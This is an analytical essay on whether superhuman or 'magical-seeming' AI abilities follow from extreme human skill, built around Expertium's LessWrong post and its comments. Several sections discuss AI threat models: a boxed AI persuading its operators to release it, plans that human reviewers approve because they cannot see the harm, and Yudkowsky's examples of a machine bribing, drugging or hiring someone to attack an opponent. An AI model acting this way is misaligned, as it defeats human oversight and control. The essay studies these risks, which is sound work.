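# Does general intelligence explain superhuman or magical-seeming abilities?

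## The argument from extreme human skill

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers expect such a system to perform feats that humans would call impossible. Others expect a powerful but fairly ordinary technology, and often reply that "intelligence is not magic". One response to them is the argument from extreme human skill. A few people already do things that most others would have called impossible, such as naming a country from a photograph of its sky, and if human intelligence can do this, a much greater intelligence should be able to do more.

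Expertium (2025) gave a compact version of this argument in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*. The pseudonymous post appeared in June 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Expertium had seen a commenter on the writer Scott Alexander's blog argue that a superintelligent AI could do nothing too weird and that the future would therefore be business as usual. Expertium agrees that no mind, however intelligent, can override the laws of physics, but argues that people's threshold for what counts as magic is so low that other humans can cross it without any help from AI.

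The post gives five examples, described here as Expertium tells them. Trevor Rainbolt, known for playing a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken, correctly placed a picture of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia, recognised Jordan from its pavement, and can name a country after seeing a photo for a tenth of a second. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the Mexican drug trafficker, ran his empire from prison. The artist Stephen Wiltshire spent 20 minutes in a helicopter over New York, then made a nineteen-foot drawing of the city with the right number of floors and windows on every building. Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against three people, and also against ten, and can memorise a position from a famous game in two seconds. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the telephone, without being able to see their facial expressions.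 Commenters questioned several of the details, and the section on what explains extreme human skill checks them against the record.

Expertium thinks Guzmán and Voss matter most because they bear on whether people could control an AI. One old proposal is "boxing", or cutting the system off from the world. Expertium's own copy of the post describes the box as text-only chat. On this view, an AI might be able to make a hostile person cooperative with a few minutes of conversation, since a man has already done it over the telephone.

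### What "not magic" rules out

"Magic" in this dispute usually means, loosely, a feat that an ordinary observer would have judged impossible before seeing it, so whether a feat counts depends partly on the observer. The next section covers the strict sense, which concerns plans whose success an observer could not foresee even when shown them. Neither sense requires breaking a law of nature, and Rainbolt broke none if he did identify Indonesia from its sky.

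This is why people with very different expectations can use almost the same slogan. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and writes a few lines later that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He means that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run, so even a country of geniuses would not transform the world in seconds or days. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect so much intelligence to add very little. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* draws a related point from Amodei's view, that such a system would have to search for a room-temperature superconductor recipe, since there is no reason to suppose in advance that it would simply know one.

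Cal Newport, a computer scientist, uses similar words for a different purpose in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. Arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of superintelligence, he insists that AI "is not magic; it's a technology like any other", with things it can and cannot do. He also holds that progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. That second claim is about the pace of progress, which measurements can confirm or refute whatever anyone thinks about magic.

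Amodei's limits and Newport's engineering both allow many feats that would astonish an ordinary observer. To conclude that business would continue as usual, the commenter who provoked Expertium needed a stronger premise than the laws of physics, and the slogan is not one.

### The argument in four premises

Expertium closes with the thought that if "natural" intelligence gets people this far, one should "imagine what an AGI can do". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI about as broadly able as a person.) The sentence leaves most of the inference to the reader. Spelled out, it needs something like this:

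1. Some people perform feats that most observers would have judged impossible beforehand.
2. Those feats are due to intelligence. This is the attribution step.
3. One sufficiently intelligent system would have many such skills at once, and stronger ones. This is the accumulation step.
4. Such skills give great power over people and the world. This is the power step.

From these it follows that a sufficiently intelligent AI would do things that look like magic and would gain great power by doing them.

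The post makes the attribution step by applying the phrase "natural intelligence" to all five people without comment. When asked about it in the comments, Expertium explained that the word was meant broadly and included persuasion and the ability to navigate a complex network of people, many of them adversaries. Guzmán and Voss easily qualify as intelligent in that sense. But a word that covers both Wiltshire's memory for windows and Voss's manner on the telephone may refer to one capacity or to many unrelated ones. If they are unrelated, having more of one is no reason to expect more of the others.

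General intelligence here means the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, whether that ability is one capacity or a collection. François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI can do, has argued that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, because a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied on the website of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, that the theorem has no practical bearing on a world in which the future resembles the past. His reply is enough to defend the definition, which covers many kinds of goals and not every conceivable one, but it does not show that the abilities tend to occur together. As evidence that they do, Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* cites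 the correlation between human mental abilities, while granting exceptions such as brilliant writers who cannot do mathematics.

None of the five examples directly supports the accumulation step, since each person has one speciality. A commenter called Viliam argued for that step, writing that one person with one extreme skill is close to business as usual, but a single mind with all such skills would be "a completely different game", especially since software can run many copies of itself in parallel. Expertium agreed, and pointed out that language models already have expert or above-average knowledge in many fields at once. Viliam also argued that either there is some specific human ability that AI can never reach, or AI can become "insanely powerful". But AI might reach every human ability without any one system having them all, if it reaches them in separate systems, or decades apart,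 or at a cost that makes some of them rarely worth using.

The definition of superintelligence does not establish the accumulation step. IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* explains that the words "virtually all" in the usual definition separate a superintelligence from systems that outperform humans only within a bounded set of tasks. A specialised system such as a chess engine, built or trained for one kind of task, can beat every human at that task while being useless at anything else. A superintelligence therefore has many superhuman skills by definition, but whether anyone will build one is an open question, and five gifted humans are no evidence about that. It is also unclear how much room there is above the best humans. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, reports Chollet's view that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that adding to it is less like making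 a tower taller than like making a ball rounder. If he is right, the "stronger ones" may amount to less than the phrase suggests.

Three of the five examples have little to do with power. Being able to draw Manhattan from memory, or beat ten opponents without seeing the boards, gives a person no particular power over other people. Guzmán and Voss got other people to do things, which is presumably why Expertium singles them out. The argument's step from skill to power therefore depends on two cases, and Guzmán was already rich and well connected before he went to prison.

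### Two readings

The strong reading of the argument uses all four premises and concludes that a superintelligence would have magical abilities and be powerful because of them. A weaker one, the calibration reading, needs only the first premise and concludes that our sense of what is impossible is a poor guide to what skill can achieve. On this reading it does not matter whether Rainbolt is a genius or has merely looked at a very large number of roads, because either way he did something that someone had thought impossible.

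Expertium's post contains both readings. The title, which refers to a low threshold for magic, states the calibration reading, while the last line requires the strong one. A reader who agrees with the title can go on to accept the last line without noticing that it depends on three further premises. Much of the disagreement under the post is between people defending the calibration reading and people attacking the strong one.

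The calibration reading has its own weakness, which is how the examples are selected. Expertium chose five cases because they were astonishing. They show that people sometimes judge a possible thing impossible, but they cannot show how often, because the list leaves out everything people correctly judged impossible. "A poor guide" is a claim about the rate of error, which five errors cannot establish. They do refute the assumption that the rate is zero, and a person who says "that could never happen" without giving a further reason is relying on something close to that assumption.

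### Intuition pumps

Cole Wyeth, the post's most persistent critic in the comments, called it an intuition pump, a term for an example or thought experiment meant to make a conclusion feel right without proving it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the term in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), a commentary on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside take him for a speaker. The man understands nothing, so Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett replied that the thought experiment was "a persuader or pedagogical tool" rather than a means of discovery, and that Searle had obtained his intuitions by describing the case misleadingly.

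Even Dennett has not been quite clear about whether "intuition pump" is an insult. In the interview that Brockman (1996) published as *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, he says that he first used the term derogatorily, but also that such devices are fine in the right hands: "They're not arguments, they're stories." He lists Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon among them. In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he protests that readers were wrong to take the term as disparaging, and says that some intuition pumps are excellent, some dubious and only a few deceptive.

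The label "intuition pump" comes with a test that is more useful than the label itself. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, traces the test to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who advised treating the story as a device with many settings and "turn[ing] all the knobs". This means changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the conclusion still feels compelling. For the Chinese Room, Hofstadter and Dennett varied the system's material and size, the accuracy of its computation, the kind of being inside and how fast it works, and found that the intuition shifted. They advised mistrusting any conclusion that depends on an oversimplification in the story. In Dennett's view, even a failed pump has some value, because the failure may show what was wrong with its assumptions.

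The details of Expertium's examples can also be changed. Several commenters pointed out that when a machine performs the feat, such as a chess engine playing without seeing a physical board, nobody is amazed or draws conclusions about minds in general. If a person has practised one task all day for years, the feat is still impressive, but we are less inclined to credit it to intelligence. The subject matter can change too. If the man with the telephone recites ten thousand digits of pi to the bank robbers, the feat is at least as hard to believe, but it gives him no influence over them. Viliam changed the details in the other direction by imagining a superhero who can copy the abilities of anyone he sees and use them all in parallel. The sense of overwhelming power returns, but only because the story now stipulates that he accumulates abilities.

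Each of these changes affects the strong reading. The calibration reading still holds after the changes involving practice and pi, because in both versions an observer has underrated what a human can do. It is weaker when a machine replaces the human. Most people think a person couldn't draw a whole city from memory, but they aren't surprised that a computer can store one. The examples show people misjudging the limits of human brains, and concluding that they misjudge the limits of machines in the same way requires an extra assumption.

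### "Too strange to happen"

The calibration reading affects how we should treat predictions that sound absurd, such as the forecast that an AI in a text-only box would persuade its operators to let it out. If the reading is right, saying that the idea belongs in a film gives almost no reason to disbelieve it. Someone might instead object that no operator can release the system alone, because everyone with authority over its release must agree. The five examples do nothing to remove that obstacle, so one would have to find out whether it holds. Amodei's remarks about hardware and experiments also concern specific obstacles, which is why he can expect a great deal from AI and still deny that it will all come at once.

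The same applies to predictions that people would like to believe. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the claim that humanity should accept more climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that would then solve the problem. The paper finds too little reason to think that a system able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify substantial risks. The examples of Rainbolt and Wiltshire don't weaken that conclusion, because it rests on the lack of evidence for the promise, not on how fantastic the promise sounds. Staking the climate on a superintelligence would require the strong reading, with all four premises well supported, and a timetable. Precautions against a persuasive AI require much less, because a danger can be worth guarding against long before anyone has shown that it is likely.

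## The case that superintelligence would look like magic

The argument that a superintelligence would have magic-like powers long predates Expertium's list of five gifted humans. It centres on magic in the strict sense, where seeing the plan doesn't help an observer because it relies on facts they lack. Yudkowsky set out this idea in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many of the AI entries. Other writers have added arguments from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the psychology of experts, and the things software can do that people cannot.

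### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. A chess program is uncontainable in this sense for anyone who plays worse than it does, even if it runs on a laptop with no network connection.

Chess shows the weak form of the argument. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself, so anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict some of its moves. But few people would call its play magic, because a spectator still knows the rules and what counts as winning, and can often see afterwards why a move was good.

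The strong form requires an agent that knows something we don't. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the tenth or eleventh century who wants a cooler house. She understands the problem and may have good ideas, such as building somewhere colder or running water from the stream through the living room. If she were shown a detailed drawing of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a demonstration, she would see pipes, a fan and a circulating fluid. To understand why this would cool a room, she would need to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive a compressor. Even if she had drawn the exact blueprint herself by accident, she would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

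We lose to Deep Blue because we fail to think of the right moves. A medieval householder would not think of the air conditioner, and she would not recognise it as a solution even if someone showed her the drawing. This difference matters for the common precaution of having people approve an AI's plans before they are carried out. A reviewer can often check a plan he could never have invented, much as a chess student can follow a grandmaster's analysis. But if a harmful plan relies on facts he doesn't know, he may approve it because he sees no way for it to do harm.

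An agent can surprise us without being smarter than we are. Arbital says an AI could do things nobody expected by searching a part of the possibilities that humans handle badly, while still being less competent than a human overall. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are like this. Similarly, when we fail to predict what a person can do, that may reflect where we have looked more than how intelligent they are.

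### Tic-tac-toe and real-world chess

Tic-tac-toe is so small a game that an ordinary person can learn to play it perfectly, and then even the most intelligent possible opponent can do no better than draw. Every agent is therefore containable in tic-tac-toe, considered purely as a logical game, so whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain as well as on the agent.

A game on a real board in a real room offers more ways to win, because the rules restrict only what happens on the board. Yudkowsky gives some silly examples. In chess, a player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch the pieces while he looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. A machine might even use its own circuits as a radio to connect to the internet. In his tic-tac-toe version, the machine gets online and offers a bystander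 twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich when it has too many entangled possibilities for us to survey. He holds that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because most real things interact with many others. He thinks we should assign at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable to any superintelligence with more complicated options than reporting whether mathematical statements have proofs. He doesn't derive this figure from a calculation, so it is best read as a statement of how little confidence he thinks anyone is entitled to.

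Two arguments support the strong form. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, since it is complicated and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it often came as a surprise. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

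There are also reasons to limit this argument. We know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand the physics beneath them, so we can be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent will not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Some physical influences are also useless, such as the very slight pull on the Moon from a pebble thrown on Earth, which nobody could use to steer anything. The absence of visible aliens (the Fermi paradox) is weak evidence against the most extravagant powers, such as faster-than-light travel, which would make that absence harder to explain. The historical induction is also weaker in some fields than in others. It gives little reason to expect a surprise in the chemistry of lead, and rather more to expect one in how a tired operator responds to a message.

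### The chimpanzee and the helicopter

The air conditioner example compares people with similar brains, so proponents use other animals to illustrate a difference between kinds of mind. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the argument as an exchange between speculators and sober people. The speculators describe a chimpanzee who feels safe from humans because he has climbed a tree. He could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. They argue that a superintelligence might have strategies as far beyond our reach as the helicopter is beyond his.

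Skeptics reply that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. Perhaps our imagination is unlimited even though our intelligence is not. We cannot build a starship, but we tell stories about them, and if someone much smarter than us built one, it would be just the sort of thing we expected of them. On this view, there may be nothing left that would be as inconceivable to us as a helicopter is to a chimpanzee.

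It is a good reply, but it applies better to outcomes than to methods. A medieval person could easily imagine a cool house in summer or a man who flies, but couldn't recognise a design for either. Our stories about starships likewise describe what the ship does but are vague about the engine. Imagination is still some use as a defence. Someone who can imagine "it gets out somehow" knows not to rely entirely on the tree, even if he doesn't know which of the many possible ladders to guard against.

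Unlike the chimpanzee, the medieval householder could also learn how an air conditioner works, given time and a good teacher. Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition of superintelligence most of this literature uses, notes that other animals do not reach human cognitive abilities even with intensive training. So the chimpanzee lacks more than information, and this difference favours the speculators. Whether a superintelligence would have powers that no one could explain to us, even after we had seen them, is an open question, and Yudkowsky lists it as one. The starship reply is strongest here, because humans can write down, share and check reasoning that is too long for any one person to hold in mind.

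How much the comparison should worry us also depends on how much minds differ in intelligence. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, reports Yudkowsky's view that people badly misjudge these differences. They picture the gap between an average person and Einstein as about equal to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky says the human gap is trivial compared with the immense animal one, measured by neurons or by the evolutionary work required. If he is right, all humans fall within a narrow band, so the most gifted of us are a poor indication of what greater intelligence would be like.

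Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, found evidence against the idea that the range of human ability is narrow. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and they should have crossed a narrow range quickly. Alexander considers several explanations. Harmful mutations might produce a wide range of human ability without showing that brains are easy to improve, just as breaking random parts of a machine makes it worse without showing how to make it better. Or humans may be so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are enormous.

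A crude index of brain size relative to body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5, and it settles nothing. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice and humans only three times as high as chimpanzees, which makes the first step larger. By subtraction, the steps are 2 and 5, which makes the second larger. (Both calculations put all minds on one line, an assumption that a later section examines.)

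Either answer is compatible with the magic argument, because both leave room above the human range. If the range is narrow, an AI that reached the level of an average person might pass Einstein soon afterwards. If it is wide, AI would take longer to cross it, as it did in chess. Alexander finds that case worrying too, because evolution would have made humans vastly more intelligent in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once you have the right design. He admits that this does not match how much work it took to improve chess engines.

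### Better experts than humans

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala makes a less dramatic argument. Writing in 2017, before today's language models, he asked what makes human experts good and whether a machine could have more of it. He answered the first question with research from psychologists who study expertise. Experts have built up mental representations, stored patterns that they use to recognize a situation, predict what will happen next and decide what to do. Novices have to reason through the options, and they often do badly because they don't know which details matter.

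One of his cases, from the psychologist Gary Klein, shows how such skill can seem magical even to the person who has it. A fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, with oddly little effect. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed. At first he credited extrasensory perception. In a later interview he worked out that the room had felt wrong because it was too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for a fire that hot. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had sensed a mismatch between the scene and the pattern he had learned from other fires.

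Sotala then looks for human limits that a machine might not share. One is the size of mental simulations, which Klein puts at around three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of model in one simulation would take far more computing power. Even modest improvements may make predictions much more accurate. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably weren't weighing vastly more factors than everyone else.

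The other limit is how well people learn from experience. Some people learn faster than others from the same experience, partly, it seems, because they have better working memory and control of attention. A machine that was better still in these respects might need less data as well as less time. It could also study in ways no person could sustain. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then working out why they were wrong, but the exercise is tiring. Software could do this with many games at once, and do the equivalent with everything else it takes in.

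One objection is that returns may diminish and humans may already have most of what intelligence can give, which is close to Chollet's suggestion that intelligence has an upper bound. Sotala replies that human brains face constraints unrelated to the value of thinking, such as the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed at which neurons send signals, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly where those constraints stopped us. He also cites a long-running American study of gifted young people. About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom quarter of the study's top 1 per cent of ability, 7.5 per cent of those in the top quarter, and 19 per cent of a group selected at one in ten thousand. These figures cannot separate ability from the opportunities that come with it, and they stop at the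 top of the human range, but they do count against the idea that the benefits run out before that point.

Sotala claims less than the speculators do. He accepts that long-range prediction has limits (discussed in the section on power) and rejects the fictional mastermind who plans for every contingency in advance. The superintelligence he describes would instead react and relearn faster than its opponents, as a strong player can beat a weak one without working out the whole game at the first move.

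A footnote in Sotala's paper also bears on Expertium's examples. He suggests that in fields with clear measures of success and intense competition, general intelligence eventually stops mattering much to an expert, who can rely on specialised representations in every situation. These are also the fields that are easiest for machines without general intelligence to master. Chess is an obvious case, so on Sotala's account Carlsen would be a poor example of what general intelligence can do.

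### Speed and copying

A machine no cleverer than a person might also do things no person could. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes a system that only thinks faster than people do, and one made up of many smaller minds that together outperform anything that exists. John Huang, a commenter on Expertium's post, objected that we already live alongside corporations and states, whose capabilities are theoretically limitless. They can grow indefinitely and hire people with whatever skills they lack.

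Another commenter, Davidmanheim, answered that organisations cannot copy their people at a cost proportional to the number of copies, cannot run faster than human speed, and manage projects badly because of their members' incentives. Viliam added that a company can't hire Elon Musk, and would get at most sixteen hours a day from him if it could, while an AI with his skills could run a thousand copies of itself.

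But a thousand copies of one person would share the same blind spots. A thousand copies of a weak chess player, conferring over one board, would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen. Copying multiplies the work done but only sometimes improves the best idea anyone has. Speed and copying therefore lead most directly to magic in the loose sense, such as a year of engineering finished in a few days. They lead to magic in the strict sense only if the extra thinking uncovers facts that nobody else knows.

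### Copying every skill

Viliam meant his superhero, who copies the skills of anyone he sees, to represent AI. The idea is that a sufficiently capable system can learn anything a human can learn to do, and does not have to be limited to one speciality.

Cole Wyeth, who called Expertium's post an intuition pump, asked why anyone should imagine that an AGI would have this ability, and whether any very smart humans had acquired several seemingly magical abilities. He agreed that if some had, and if AI went well beyond the human level, the result would be quite dangerous. But he objected that the superhero story "seems to assume most of the conclusion". He added that whether current systems have such an ability depends mostly on training data, which he expected to become available in time.

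He also doubted that a few of the skills would make anyone "god emperor", because a camera and a chess engine already provide two of them.

Expertium answered that an AI with more than one magical ability is a straightforward extrapolation from the breadth of knowledge language models already have. Expertium suggested abilities such as working out where a photograph was taken, forecasting, naming a book's author from a single paragraph, and guessing a speaker's age from a short recording.

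The answer meets part of the challenge. Wyeth asked about humans with several magical abilities, and the obvious reply is that extreme skill usually takes years of practice and people have only one life to practise in. Software that can study many subjects in parallel does not face that limit, and the breadth of language models suggests that machines need not specialise as people do. But above-average knowledge of many fields is far short of surpassing the best specialist in every field, and a system might be good at a thousand things but extraordinary at only two. Wyeth was right that the superhero story assumes a copying power that still has to be demonstrated. A later section looks at how far AI systems have demonstrated it.

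### Cleverness or accumulated knowledge?

The air conditioner is the most persuasive example on this side, but it does not compare a cleverer mind with a duller one, because everyone in it is an ordinary human, as Yudkowsky himself points out. The greatest scholar of the tenth century would have been as baffled by the drawing as the householder. A modern repairman of average ability would recognise it at once because he has the results of a thousand years of other people's work, including that of the people who made the pipes. The helicopter in the chimpanzee example also came from the accumulated work of many people, rather than from one human inventing it from nothing.

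A LessWrong essay, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, takes this objection further with a thought experiment in which a hundred modern people are sent back to ancient Rome. They know an enormous amount that the Romans don't, but even with a machine gun each, they could not bring down the empire, because the Romans would adapt and the ammunition would run out. They could not make more guns either, since making modern devices requires a whole technological civilisation. The essay's intended lesson for AI is that thinking harder does not, on its own, provide the means to carry out the resulting ideas.

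The best reply starts by accepting the point about knowledge. If a lead in knowledge is enough to make one group's methods unrecognisable to another group with the same brains, then an AI could do the same to us by knowing important things that we don't, without having a mysterious new kind of mind. Being cleverer or faster is a way to find those things out. A system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would fit a thousand years of thinking into one year. However, the discoveries behind the air conditioner took experiments as well as thought, and faster thinking does not by itself speed up experiments.

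How strong the reply is therefore depends on the field. Sotala argues that mathematics and software security need little contact with the outside world, beyond finding the relevant material. A system could test its predictions about human behaviour against the vast and growing record online. Physics would probably need new experiments. As an example of a discovery made from existing data, Sotala cites researchers who used fairly crude statistics to find that men who "like" a Facebook page about being confused after waking from naps are more likely to be heterosexual. He thinks human experts would have been unlikely to anticipate this. Experts shown a plan that depended on it would have had little reason to expect the plan to work, which makes the finding strict magic on a very small scale.

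The hundred people in Rome are also a less exact parallel than they look, because they have the knowledge but not the factories. An AI built today would be surrounded by factories, laboratories and delivery companies, and would mostly need ways to get people to use them on its behalf. The comparison is better for plans that depend on machinery nobody has made yet, where the AI would face the same delays as the time travellers. The comparison also concerns power more than foresight. An engineer's drawing of an air conditioner would be strictly magical to the Romans, but it wouldn't cool a room unless someone could build the machine.

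### What depends on the human feats

The arguments in this section would not change if Rainbolt's best guesses were luck and Wiltshire had miscounted the windows. The argument from uncontainability rests on the example of air conditioners and on how many options the real world offers. The argument from chimpanzees does not use either man's abilities. Sotala's argument needs research on human experts, but ordinary experts, such as forecasters and a fireman, are enough. The arguments from speed and copying depend on facts about software.

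Only Viliam's argument relies on the feats as stated, because they are the abilities he wants to add together. But even his argument could do without them. A single system with the skills of a good chemist, programmer, lawyer and several thousand other competent professionals, all available at once and in many copies, would be formidable even if none of the skills was astonishing. Wyeth's question about how the system got those skills would remain.

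Alexander does connect the feats to the chimpanzee, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. He writes that if Rainbolt is anywhere near as good as he looks, he is as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimpanzee, and anyone who failed to predict him should expect to be even more surprised by a superintelligence. The comparison works as a warning about overconfidence, which is the calibration reading again, but it fails as a measure of the distance between Rainbolt and the rest of us. Rainbolt has explained some of his methods, which include knowing what roadside posts look like in different countries and which of Google's camera cars covered which region. An observer who hadn't heard this might see no reason to look at the car, so the trick is magical in a small way even in the strict sense. But a sentence of explanation is enough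 to remove the mystery, whereas explaining the air conditioner would take a course in physics, and no explanation anyone has tried works on the chimpanzee.

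## The case that the examples show specialised skill

Cole Wyeth thinks Expertium's conclusion is probably right. He agrees that an AGI may do things that look like magic to us, and he has little doubt that people could in principle build a very dangerous one. But he doesn't think five remarkable people are good evidence for Expertium's conclusion. He thinks the real questions are how long AGI will take, what it will cost, and how centralised and agentic (able to pursue goals on its own) it will be, and the examples don't help answer any of these.

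His comments contain several objections, and some are stronger than others.

### Experience in a narrow field

The first objection is to attributing the feats to intelligence. Wyeth suspects that most of them come from some mixture of ability and circumstances that stretches the definition of intelligence. Apart from Guzmán's case, he thinks the examples show that people with enough experience can become very impressive in a restricted field. If many ordinary people would have gained much the same skill as Rainbolt from years of looking at roads, his guesses are evidence of what practice can do. A later section covers the research on practice.

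A commenter called Mars_Will_Be_Ours replied that a more intelligent being takes in more from the same experience and processes it faster, so it should pick up magical-seeming skills sooner and eventually reach a higher ceiling. On this view, intelligence turns into skill through practice, so both contribute. That may well be true, but Expertium's examples don't support it, because they don't include how fast these five people learned compared with others who practised for the same number of hours.

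### Money and connections

Of the five, only Guzmán seemed particularly dangerous to Wyeth, who guessed that Guzmán could run an empire from prison because he arrived with plenty of money and connections. Expertium replied that intelligence in the broad sense includes persuasion and handling adversaries. Expertium conceded that an AI in a box would have no money to bribe guards, but doubted that this would make a big difference.

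The first part of this answer settles what the word covers, but it doesn't answer Wyeth's question, which was how much of Guzmán's success depended on that ability. A less intelligent man with the same fortune and loyal associates might have done equally well, or he might have lost everything in a month. Finding out would require comparing Guzmán with other rich traffickers in prison, which nobody in the discussion did.

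Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, offered a better example: Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over his prison guards with propaganda and through them contacted a terrorist group outside. According to the commenter, he stayed in prison only because the group was planning to assassinate the tsar and didn't want an escape to interfere. If the story is accurate, Nechayev won over his guards without the suitcases of cash that Guzmán used, which largely answers the complaint about money. But he is still only one prisoner, and he is remembered because he succeeded.

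A commenter called Mis-Understandings dropped the claim that intelligence explains such abilities. In this commenter's view, people worry that an AGI will develop dangerous capabilities, and they call this intelligence because they associate intelligence with gaining capabilities. A system that was partly dumb, or relied on brute force, could still be capable enough to beat us.

The reply is correct about danger, since a machine that can talk someone into opening the box is dangerous whether or not it is really intelligent. But the reply also removes the link between the five people and AI. Expertium ends by asking us to imagine more of whatever these people have. If all they have in common is that each is very capable at something, their feats give us no reason to expect anything in particular from a machine, and we would do better to examine the machine's capabilities directly.

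### The chess engine

Wyeth's shortest objection is that chess engines can already beat several people at once without seeing a board, "including (presumably) Magnus Carlsen", though they are not smarter than Carlsen. Engines outplay the best humans with almost no general intelligence. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov 28 years before Wyeth made this objection.

The chess engine is a counterexample to the rule that anything that performs an extreme feat must be extremely intelligent. Inferring Carlsen's intelligence from his chess therefore requires further evidence about how humans come to play chess well. His skill may still depend on his intelligence, because he and the engine may reach good moves in different ways.

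A defender of the argument could add that programmers used general intelligence to write the engines, so superhuman chess is indirectly an achievement of general intelligence. This is a good reason to think that a superintelligence could acquire many superhuman skills, since it could build tools as people do. But it doesn't make Carlsen a better example, because he got good at chess by playing it.

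### Evidence that both explanations predict

Wyeth also says the post is convincing "only if you've already accepted a certain model of intelligence". A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an example can feel convincing while adding nothing.

Take two explanations of extreme skill. According to G, it comes mainly from general intelligence, and according to P, it comes mainly from practice. Both can be partly true, but suppose that one of them is the main explanation. Let E be the observation that people like Rainbolt and Carlsen exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says:

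odds of G over P after seeing E = odds before × (probability of E if G is true ÷ probability of E if P is true)

The world has billions of people, so both explanations make it almost certain that somebody will be astonishingly good at something. If the probability is 0.99 under each, the fraction is 0.99 ÷ 0.99, or 1, and the odds don't change. Readers who were 30 or 90 per cent sure of G remain as sure as they were, though those at 90 may feel that the examples have confirmed it.

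Evidence can shift them only if it is more likely under one of G and P than under the other. Such evidence could be that the same people also excel in unrelated fields. Suppose the probability of finding that they do is 0.6 if G is true and 0.1 if P is true.

| Belief in G at the start | After learning that such people exist | If they also excel in unrelated fields | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
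| 30% | 30% | 72% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 80% |

Wyeth wanted this kind of evidence when he asked for examples of very smart humans with several magical abilities. The second field has to be separate from the first, so Carlsen's blindfold play hardly counts. As the commenter ChristianKl pointed out, reading many moves ahead already requires a player to hold positions in his head. The test is also a little biased against G, since mastering one field may leave no time for another. A fairer test would be to give champions and ordinary people the same number of hours in a subject new to all of them and see whether the champions learn faster.

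The same reasoning applies to Voss. Lukas Finnveden, who called his impression uninformed, suggested that surrender is often the sensible choice for hostage takers in America once the police have surrounded them. If so, a negotiator who talks them out has persuaded frightening people to do what was already best for them. Finnveden finds that impressive, but he would expect recorded cases of it even if persuasive ability levels off not far above Voss's.

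### Looking for extremes

The examples were also found by searching for people with astonishing abilities. If one person in a hundred million has a particular ability, about eighty people alive have it, and a few of them can be found online. There are thousands of such abilities, so it is easy to find five examples. The search would succeed whether the cause was general intelligence, practice, an unusual memory or a mixture that differs from person to person.

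Selecting one person's best attempts has a similar effect. Adele Lopez, another commenter, described the eight-minute Rainbolt video as "heavily cherry-picked" and recommended his second channel as a better guide to his real skill. A hypothetical player with a one-in-fifty chance of naming the right country from a picture of the sky would get about twenty right in a thousand tries, which is enough for a very impressive video. Measuring Rainbolt's own hit rate would require a record of all his attempts.

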